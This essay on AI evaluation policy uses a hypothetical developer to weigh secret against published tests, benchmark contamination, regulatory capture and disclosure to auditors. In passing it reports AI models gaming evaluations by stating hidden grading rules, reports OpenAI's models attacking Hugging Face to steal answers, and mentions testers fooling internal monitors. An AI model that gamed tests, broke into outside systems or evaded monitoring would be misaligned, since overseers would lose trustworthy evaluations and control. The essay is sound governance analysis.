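Suppose a bank would earn 2 from lending to small businesses, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator's secret model rates such loans as very risky, which would cost the bank 10 in extra requirements. The expected cost is 3, which is more than the bank would earn, so it doesn't lend, even though the model probably doesn't rate the loans as very risky. The regulator could solve this by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams show that it may still do better to disclose something about the model, for example when capital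 shortfalls would not be very costly.

Larch might react similarly to a secret biology test. If it didn't know what the testers would count as dangerous help, it could have the model refuse every question about viruses, including those from medical students. Publishing some examples of acceptable answers would make that less likely.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed disclosing almost everything about the Fed's stress test for banks. The Fed would publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients every year, and invite comments on important changes to the models and on each year's hypothetical recession. It expected the public to have more confidence that the test was fair, academics and analysts to suggest improvements, banks to plan better, and investors to get a clearer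 picture of each bank's risks.

Banks had wanted this for years, and their trade groups had sued for it. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the program had always had limited transparency and no meaningful appeals process. She was disappointed that it took a lawsuit to change that.

Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, predicted that banks would game the models by moving into assets whose risks the models understate and by making their balance sheets look safer around the test date (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025). They might also buy temporary protection against losses, which they could not maintain in a real crisis. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models and all end up with the Fed's blind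 spots. The Fed could not make the models secret again if publishing them turned out to be a mistake.

Barr said that changes to three groups of models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in recent tests. That was the effect of the Fed rewriting the models, not of publishing them, so it doesn't measure gaming. The Fed also expected changes elsewhere to offset most of it. Barr complained that the proposal accepted there would be more gaming but didn't try to estimate how much, and his statement gave no estimate either.

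The Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. According to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the rules are close to the proposal, and Barr again voted against them. One change should make gaming a little harder, because banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year and only the worse result will count. From 2028 the Fed will average two years of results when it sets requirements. Earlier in the year, the Federal Reserve (2026) had frozen the existing requirements until 2027 so it could base new ones on models that took account of public comments. It will therefore be some time before anyone can tell whether Barr was right.

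Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) describes an alternative Barr had suggested, which would separate the test from the amount of capital a bank must hold. A bank has much less reason to game a test that doesn't set its capital requirement, but it also has less reason to do well on it. A similar separation would therefore suit AI developers only if something else forced them to act on bad results.

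### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In one well-documented case, Volkswagen gamed the official American emissions test, which was public and predictable. A car sat on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

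Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014, using a test the cars' software was not designed to detect. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

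Volkswagen exploited the test's fixed pattern, not the public emissions limit. If the limit had been secret, the researchers could not have known that emitting 15 times as much was illegal. In response, the EPA kept the limits public but told carmakers that it would add road tests and other checks, which it would not describe in advance.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was deliberate fraud by one company, so it can't show how often others game their tests, though it does show that high stakes are not enough to prevent gaming. Volkswagen eventually paid more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and other costs, but penalties deter only companies that expect to be caught.

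### How much leaked questions raise AI scores

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by contaminating a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model. One had extra training on ordinary material, and the other also trained on the complete questions from six public tests. The second scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average. A difference of that size could move Larch from safely below its 70% mark to well above it.

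It is harder to find out how often this happens in models that companies release. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four models from Chinese companies. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the answers, that the researchers had not shown them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of a well-known coding test, including a spelling mistake, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

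The researchers then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average without leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, Baidu's model fell from first place to last. The true effect of the leak is likely smaller than 16.6 points, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The results also don't show whether anyone at Baidu put the test into the training data on purpose. But a model is very unlikely to produce a whole test, including its typing errors, unless its training data included a copy.

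Developers can also train a model for a test without using the test's own questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones. The same study ran two models on 89 coding tasks and then on slightly altered versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 models on four tests, first with the original wording and then with paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts. But most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study can't show whether the problem has become worse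 since then.

A stable ranking is enough for a customer who wants to know which model is best. But a hazard review usually compares a score with a fixed threshold, so it can reach the wrong conclusion even if every company's scores rise together.

The direction of the error matters too. If Larch 4 has memorised the answers to the 200 biology questions, it will look more dangerous than it is, and Larch may pay for a study it didn't need. If it has memorised the right responses to a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, it will look safer than it is. Leaked tests of good behaviour are therefore more worrying than leaked tests of dangerous knowledge, unless somebody is deliberately training the model to fail the knowledge tests.

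*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) offers some evidence about safety tests. It updated the harmful requests in a public test from 2024 and ran both versions on 14 models. On a scale where 1 means refusing every request, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new version. Two models dropped by about 0.2, but the two best kept their perfect scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a much larger gap for one safety filter, which scored 91.0% on 1,300 published prompts and 33.8% on 145 unpublished ones.

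Both results are consistent with developers training towards published safety tests, but the new prompts may also have been harder. An experiment that leaks the questions on purpose would separate these two explanations more cleanly than either study can.

### What a developer can safely publish

A developer can game any requirement it can meet without making the model safer. Specific questions are the clearest example, followed by detailed scoring rules. If Larch's markers take off points only for certain phrases, training can remove the phrases without changing the behaviour. A numerical pass mark on a public test has the same weakness. xAI's old limit on dishonesty, for example, was easy for outsiders to check but also easy to train for.

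The broader threshold is much harder to game. Larch can satisfy a rule against giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon only by building a model that doesn't give that help or by preventing people from getting it. Larch can still misjudge whether it has succeeded, but keeping the rule secret wouldn't improve its judgement.

Knowing that five people review the evidence and that the chief executive makes the final decision doesn't help anyone pass a test either. Larch could undermine a rule protecting dissent if it appointed five reviewers who never disagree. But it could do that just as easily if the rule were private, and outsiders would then have no reason to ask why the reviewers always agreed.

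The rules about what triggers a review are somewhere in between. Schools provide a warning. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) studied 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students. Schools usually punished the weaker student more harshly, but the gap grew substantially around exam time, and only in the year groups that took the exams. The schools were apparently keeping weak students away from the test.

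Similarly, a developer could avoid triggering a review by describing a new model as a minor update, or by stopping its training just below a legal threshold such as SB 53's 10^26 operations. Publishing a broad trigger like OpenAI's would address this, because it is harder to avoid than a single number. If the trigger is public, outsiders can also notice when an obviously more capable model has not had a review.

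### Secret questions under public rules

Larch could publish the rules of its test and keep only the questions secret. Readers would know which hazards the test covers, how many questions it has, how Larch chose the questions and marked the answers, and what happens at 70%. They could object that the test ignores an important hazard, or that the pass mark is too generous, without seeing any of the questions.

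Lazear's example shows why this can work better than either full secrecy or full publication. When the penalty is 4, Larch fixes 20 hazards if the items are public and none if they are secret. Now suppose the regulator announces a list of 70 hazards and says it will test 20 of them, but doesn't reveal which 20. Each hazard on the list has a 20 in 70 chance of being tested, so the average penalty for ignoring it is 1.14, and Larch fixes all 70.

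Larch would still ignore the 30 hazards that are not on the list, so the regulator should change the list from time to time. The police do this when they concentrate on one offence for a while and then switch to another. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime, even though they leave other times or places with less policing.

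New questions also make memorisation less likely. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to guess missing parts of test questions, which is much easier for a model that has seen the question before. The models did far worse on newly written questions than on those from established public tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how much governments can learn from a score depends partly on the age of the test and how widely its questions have spread.

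Changing the questions makes scores from different years harder to compare. If Larch 3 scored 74% on the old questions and Larch 4 scores 69% on the new ones, Larch 4 may be less dangerous or the new questions may be harder. Larch can find out by giving the new questions to Larch 3. If Larch 3 scores 64% on them, the new questions are harder and Larch 4 has more of the tested knowledge than Larch 3.

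Another option is to publish half the questions and keep the other half private. Readers can then see what the test is like, and a model that does much better on the public half has probably memorised some of it. *GIM* (2026), which presents a test of general reasoning, used this check on 47 versions of various models and found almost no difference between scores on the two halves. Larch could publish that comparison with every result.

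Larch can publish a set of questions too, once it has retired them. An independent biologist could then judge them, although only after Larch had made its decision. To prove that it hasn't swapped the questions in the meantime, Larch could publish a digital fingerprint of the file on the day of the test. This short code changes if anyone alters a single letter, so people can check it against the questions when they come out. Some biology questions will always be too dangerous to publish, so Larch would need a trusted outsider to review those in private.

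Secret questions can leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined a set of computing tasks whose grading rules are hidden from the models. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges for all four voices that the hidden grading program checks, none of which were in the instructions. A model could learn ordinary vocal ranges from a music textbook, so this example alone proves little. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated what appeared to be hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automated judge identified these cases, so some may be mistakes. Models may also try to steal the answers, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack. Developers need to protect secret questions about as well as they protect model weights, and replace them when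 they suspect a leak.

The biggest weakness of secret tests is that the people who write them know the questions. Larch wrote its own 200 questions, so it could pick ones it expects Larch 4 to get wrong, try several versions of the test and keep the one with the most convenient result, or let the training team see the questions. The public could not detect this, because only Larch has the questions. A secret test written by the developer can therefore be worse than a public one, which outsiders can at least criticise.

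School exams have had this problem too. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who found that when test scores matter more, unscrupulous teachers may be more likely to change students' answers or obtain the exam in advance. Adults with a stake in the results could see exams that were kept secret from students.

Larch could reduce the risk by having a separate team write the questions and recording everyone who opens the file. Having someone outside the company write the questions and run the test would be better still. Either way, Larch can safely publish who wrote the questions, who has seen them and how many versions it tried, since none of that would help a model pass.

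## Whether published procedures lead to regulatory capture

A developer that dislikes a test can game it or try to get an easier one written into law. Publishing its own procedure may make the second easier, because legislators can copy a public document and end up with rules that serve the company instead of the public.

### How a company's rulebook could become law

Suppose Larch leads its industry and has published its framework. Capture could then happen in four steps:

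1. Legislators want to regulate dangerous models but have few experts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask for help from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.
2. The legislators find Larch's framework, which is detailed and already in use, and draft a bill that requires every developer to have something similar.
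3. The bill passes, and Larch's procedure becomes the legal minimum.
4. Rivals have to hire staff and set up reviews. Larch did this years ago, so it pays almost nothing extra.

Suppose a review system costs $10 million a year, whatever the size of the company:

| Company | Annual revenue | Extra cost of the law | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | $10 billion | Almost nothing | About 0% |
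| Established rival | $600 million | $10 million | 1.7% |
| Start-up | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |

The start-up might give up, which would leave Larch with less competition. Critics call this kind of protection a "moat".

Copying could also hurt the public without hurting any rival. If Larch's framework is weak, the law will be weak too, and Larch can answer critics by saying it complies. Exempting small companies would remove much of Larch's protection from competition but leave the low standard in place. Raising the standard would make the law more useful, but also more expensive for rivals to follow.

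### Capture without publication

Companies have other ways to influence rules that don't depend on publishing a procedure, such as controlling what officials know. If Larch keeps its framework secret, a regulator may have to rely on Larch to explain it. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that companies can also overwhelm officials with material. A 500-page framework might be nearly as hard to challenge as a secret one.

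Companies can also fund the researchers who advise governments, or hire the people who shape policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then at the Carnegie Endowment, co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its first chief global affairs officer. People who expect to work for a company might treat it leniently, but taking a job there later is not evidence of leniency. The report favoured outside testing of models, which SB 53 does not require.

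For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine the management of information. These interviews predate SB 53 and record what experts believed, so they can't show whether companies captured that law.

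More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage of major international AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence of which tactics companies use in public, but poor evidence of whether a tactic changed a law.

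### How closely the laws resemble company documents

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a law requiring large developers to have such a document, which it described as "akin to" its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months later.

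| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Suggested cut-off of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Most duties apply above $500 million in revenue |
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Report at release | System card | Summary, which can be part of a system card |
| False statements | No lying about compliance | No materially false statements about compliance or catastrophic risk |
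| Security of unreleased weights | Not included | The framework must cover it |
| Safety incidents | Not included | Reports to the state |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that existing system cards can satisfy the duty to report at release. That part of the law would therefore cost a company like Larch almost nothing.

But Anthropic was not the only possible source. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 draws extensively on the California report, which came out a month before Anthropic's proposal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and attributes their similarities to "coevolution". Many academics, companies and campaigners contributed to several of them. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped write the California report and was a vice chair of a working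 group for the EU code. This overlap makes simple copying less likely, but it also means the same few companies had a say almost everywhere.

California also adopted a framework requirement, but left out the strictest promises that companies had put in their own frameworks, such as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level. The requirement seems unlikely to protect those companies from competition, since a rival can comply with a much less demanding document.

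CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of overlap between companies' frameworks and the EU code. But European officials also included risks such as large-scale manipulation in the code, and required outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the AI Act. Legislators and officials can therefore start from a company's document and still write rules the company dislikes.

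### What legislators took out

The provisions legislators removed from the bills show clearer signs of industry influence. For example, California and New York both dropped outside checks. CSIS reports that California's legislators had added theirs only in July 2025 and that New York's had met fierce opposition.

A California Assembly committee's list of amendments to SB 53 includes simpler disclosures, lighter reporting for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and a narrower definition of some safety incidents, which now count only if they cause harm. The lighter reporting makes the law less likely to protect large developers from smaller competitors. A year later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. The narrower definition may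 be part of the reason.

A company can ask for deletions like these whether or not it has published its procedure. Publication may make those requests harder to defend, because critics can point out that the company is opposing a duty it already claims to meet.

Once a weak version passes, it can spread. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards SB 53, and a draft federal bill from June 2026 has the same core but would override state laws on AI development for three years. Georgetown University researchers warn that transparency could become "a ceiling" if the people who receive disclosures can't check them. But Illinois later restored the audit requirement, so SB 53 has not stopped every state from going further.

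### OpenAI's request to toughen SB 53

A request OpenAI made in August 2026 fits the four steps more closely. It asked California to require developers to strengthen security throughout development and to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into other companies' systems. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it.

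When OpenAI asked California for more regulation, it was already tightening its own monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California had agreed, competitors would have had to bear similar costs.

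Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could create a "moat" around established companies. Kimura has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty of compliance, because his company specialises in AI control systems and could gain customers if developers needed help with monitoring. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had already told the governor in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs.

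How much the change would protect large developers from competition depends on who has to comply and what they have to pay for. If California kept its $500 million cut-off, most start-ups would pay nothing. Some of the cost grows with the size of the company. If monitoring added 20% to the computing bill, it would cost $20 million on a $100 million training run and $200 million on a $1 billion one. The engineering work is more of a fixed cost, so it would take up a larger share of a smaller competitor's budget.

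The companies most affected would probably be large ones that monitor their models less than OpenAI does. That would help OpenAI, but a safety law is also meant to make careless companies spend more on safety. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily". Nathan Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, still welcomed the request because policymakers are not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

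### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic works with tens of thousands of them.

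When Sacks and Amodei argued about it again in August 2026, Sacks repeated the accusation and warned that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones.

Amodei's argument about start-ups is stronger than Sacks's. SB 53's revenue cut-off is five times the figure Anthropic had suggested as an example, so the law exempts more companies than that figure would have. The law also does not create the approval queue that Sacks fears.

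The exemption doesn't settle whether the law demands enough of Anthropic itself. Sacks wasn't complaining about that, but it is closer to what worried most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Companies may also prefer weak rules to ones that shield them from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades.

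### A standards body run by the companies

The leading companies may soon be able to turn their procedures into industry standards without waiting for legislators. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body led by the United States (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026).

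Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight but now plan to go ahead without it, and hope to launch the authority by early 2027. They have not said how it would enforce its standards.

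The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are moving to set up would help decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, though they could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers would have little say in rules that eventually apply to them.

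Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors before. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, a 2026 article in the antitrust newsletter The Monopoly Problem, describes how makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring organised votes in the National Fire Protection Association to keep out plastic pipes, regardless of their merits. The association helps local governments write building codes, so a private vote could affect the law. The association later reversed its decision under threat of antitrust action, and plastic pipes became common.

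Publishing the pipe standard alone would not have exposed the scheme, because a ban on plastic might have looked like an honest safety rule. Outsiders would also have needed to see the votes, the members' employers and the reasons for the decision. An AI standards body should publish all three, along with its drafts.

The newsletter nevertheless prefers a properly run standards body to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. American courts usually accept reasonable standards unless they discriminate against competitors or are plainly anticompetitive. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) are more suspicious of the companies' motives and call their request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

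### Laws that let companies write their own plans

Governments used this approach long before AI. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under this kind of regulation, a food company might have to identify where contamination could occur in its factory and plan how to prevent it, while the government decides whether the planning is good enough.

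Coglianese and Lazer found that requiring companies to write their own plans for managing risk can work well when companies differ widely and officials have trouble measuring results directly. Both conditions apply to AI developers. But they also found that officials have to be closely involved at several stages, partly because what counts as good management is often unclear. California has adopted only the easier part of this approach, requiring the plans without assigning anyone to inspect how companies carry them out.

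The research therefore suggests that firm-written rules are risky when officials can't tell a good plan from a bad one, but it doesn't support the view that such rules are capture by definition.

### The case for publication as a protection

Suppose a regulator wants to set a warning mark for biology tests. If every framework is secret, the regulator can ask Larch why 70% is the right figure but will struggle to judge the answer. If ten companies have published their marks and reasons, Larch still has influence, but a competitor can explain that it uses 50%, and an academic can point out that neither company has tested its figure on novices.

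Outsiders already scrutinize published procedures to some extent. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve frameworks, and Zhu could show which promises had weakened, only because companies had published the frameworks. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects to a few executives and officials making major decisions in "backroom meetings". Keeping the procedures secret would make those meetings more important.

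Critics who can object to a procedure may still be ignored, however. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 public comments on American federal rules for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Publication probably helps most when critics have the time and money to use the published procedures and officials have enough expertise to judge the objections.

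### Evidence that would distinguish capture from learning

A law that resembles a company's framework could be the result of capture, or of legislators sensibly adopting something that works. The following evidence would help to tell them apart:

| What to examine | Suggests capture | Suggests learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the law | Wording comes from one company, and objections from others change nothing | Wording comes from several sources, and critics' comments change the text |
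| The leading company's costs | It can carry on as before | It has to do something new |
| Smaller rivals | They leave the market or sell themselves because of compliance costs | They are exempt or can comply cheaply |
| Later amendments | The company resists any duty it does not already meet | The company accepts duties that are costly for it too |
| Places where frameworks were secret | Their laws depend less on company proposals | Their laws depend more on company proposals |

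So far the evidence is mixed. SB 53 added incident reports and security to Anthropic's proposal and exempts small companies from most duties, but its requirements to publish frameworks and release reports changed little for companies that already published both. The last row describes the most direct test of whether publication itself causes capture, and it is also the hardest to carry out, because the leading American developers had all published frameworks before the first of these laws passed. Researchers could instead compare topics. Companies have published little about internal use, so if lawmakers follow them as closely there as on testing before release, publication is probably not the main cause of capture.

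## What to give auditors and regulators instead of the public

Critics need to see a procedure to dispute it, but a company shouldn't publish every detail. If Larch published the method its testers used to get past the biology filter, anyone could copy it the same day. Under tiered disclosure, Larch would publish most of its review, show the method only to an auditor and a regulator, and keep very little to itself. Here, "auditor" means any outsider who examines confidential material, including the evaluators who test models.

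Giving information to auditors and regulators instead of the public works only if Larch needs a good reason to withhold it. The auditor must also be free to publish its findings, and the regulator must be able to demand what it needs. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and governments were arguing about both powers.

### When secrecy is justified

Companies that withhold information usually cite security, trade secrets or the need for frank discussion. Any of these reasons can be sound, or just a convenient excuse.

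If Larch cites security as its reason for withholding a passage, readers should ask what the passage would help an attacker do that they couldn't do already. Larch has good reason to hide a working method for getting past the filter, but not the fact that testers had only three days, because an attacker who knew that would still have to find a weakness. Once Larch has fixed the filter, it can publish the old method, unless the method still works on other companies' models.

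If Larch withholds something as a trade secret, readers should ask what a competitor would do differently after learning it, and whether Larch would have withheld it if it were flattering. A company that announces its filter blocks 99% of attacks can't call the block rate a trade secret when its next filter blocks 80%.

The public's need to know may outweigh even a real trade secret. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage their models' risks. They exempted sensitive commercial information only where publishing it would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If readers can't judge a danger without knowing the secret, Larch should at least show the secret to an auditor who can publish a conclusion.

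The need for frank discussion is a good reason to protect people who try out an idea and then drop it. Readers should ask whether Larch could publish the passage without the names. It could do that with the four-to-one vote and the objection about testing, much as American biosafety committees now post their minutes. The length of the tests was a fact before the reviewers met, so it isn't part of their discussion.

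Embarrassment is not a good reason, though a company can easily present it as one of the other three.

### Models that only staff use

Outsiders know least about the models that a company's own staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists what developers should reveal about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or writing training code. The list covers these models even if customers can use them too. California already receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law does not specify which facts the summaries must contain.

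The list has four categories, and the general rule is to give the public a summary and give auditors and regulators the sensitive details. Suppose Larch withholds Larch 5 from customers but lets staff use it to write training code. It could apply the rule like this:

| Category | What the developer explains | What Larch tells the public | What Larch tells auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
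| Capabilities | How the model compares with the ones customers can use | "Larch 5 is much better at finding software flaws." | The share of Larch's computing power that it uses |
| Usage | What staff use it for, and how closely people supervise it | "It writes and tests training code." | Which parts of the training system it can change |
| Safety mitigations | What the safeguards are, and how staff have tested them | "A second model monitors everything it does." | How testers fooled the second model |
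| Governance | Who can use it, and for what | "Forty staff have access. It may not change its own weights." | What staff must do if the monitor raises an alarm |

Developers would report scores on a few public tests after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They would tell auditors and regulators how an internal model was related to their public ones, then tell the public after a short delay.

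Publishing the share of computing power that a developer devotes to internal research could speed up the race that the disclosure was meant to make safer. If Larch announced that it had moved half its chips to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rougher figure, or reporting confidentially where even that would reveal too much.

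Confidential access can also lead to practical improvements. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic needed those details far more urgently than the public did.

Charnock and colleagues are too generous to developers about bad publicity. They count it among the risks of disclosure, and would let companies tell only trusted third parties how much autonomy their models have. But if Larch 5 routinely works for nine hours with nobody steering it, the public has good reason to know. That number would be of little use to competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues do argue that finding worrying practices is in a developer's own interest, because it can then fix them before they cause a serious incident.

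### What to share before training

Larch could start disclosing information before the model exists. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies tell the public or their governments when training will start and end, how much computing it will take, what data they will use and how capable they expect the model to be. They would also describe the computing cluster, its security and their plans for testing.

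Outsiders could check these figures against one another. Suppose Larch says it will train a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, using 10^26 operations in total. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so Larch needs roughly 1.9 × 10^19 operations per second. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, Larch needs nearly 39,000 chips. Either one of the figures is wrong or Larch has computing power it hasn't mentioned.

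They could also compare the plan with what happened. Belfield wants companies to name their testers in advance and state how many weeks the testers will have. If Larch had promised, before training Larch 3, to give its testers two weeks, readers could have compared that with the three days the testers got.

A company can give the public and the government different information about the same subject, such as security. It could tell the public that its data centre meets the standard it has promised, and tell the government which protections it uses. An attacker would learn little from the public statement, while officials could check whether it was true.

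A training schedule is one of the harder cases. It would help governments and outside testers prepare, but also help competitors guess the launch date. For this and several other items, Belfield lists the costs and benefits and concludes that companies must weigh them. A company can then decide that its own commercial interest weighs more. A fixed rule, such as telling the government before training and the public 30 days after training starts, would leave less room for that.

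### Who controls an auditor's report

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with private talks said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

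Evaluators had begun to work inside AI companies, and the companies worried that they would learn trade secrets. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators and preventing evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. The second seems better, because staff may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is listening, but there are few qualified evaluators to divide among the companies.

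Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI's September statement had also mentioned the need to protect confidential information, so OpenAI had never offered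 evaluators complete freedom.

A right to remove details is much weaker than a right to approve the report. Suppose an auditor writes that Larch's filter failed in 12 of 200 attacks, describes the method, and concludes that three days of testing was too short. Larch could cut the method if it had a right to remove details, but with a right of approval it could block the report's release until the auditor dropped the conclusion.

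Even a narrow right to redact can cause trouble, because a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. If Larch had a secret training method that accidentally taught its models to hide their mistakes, competitors and anyone worried about the models would both want to know about it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

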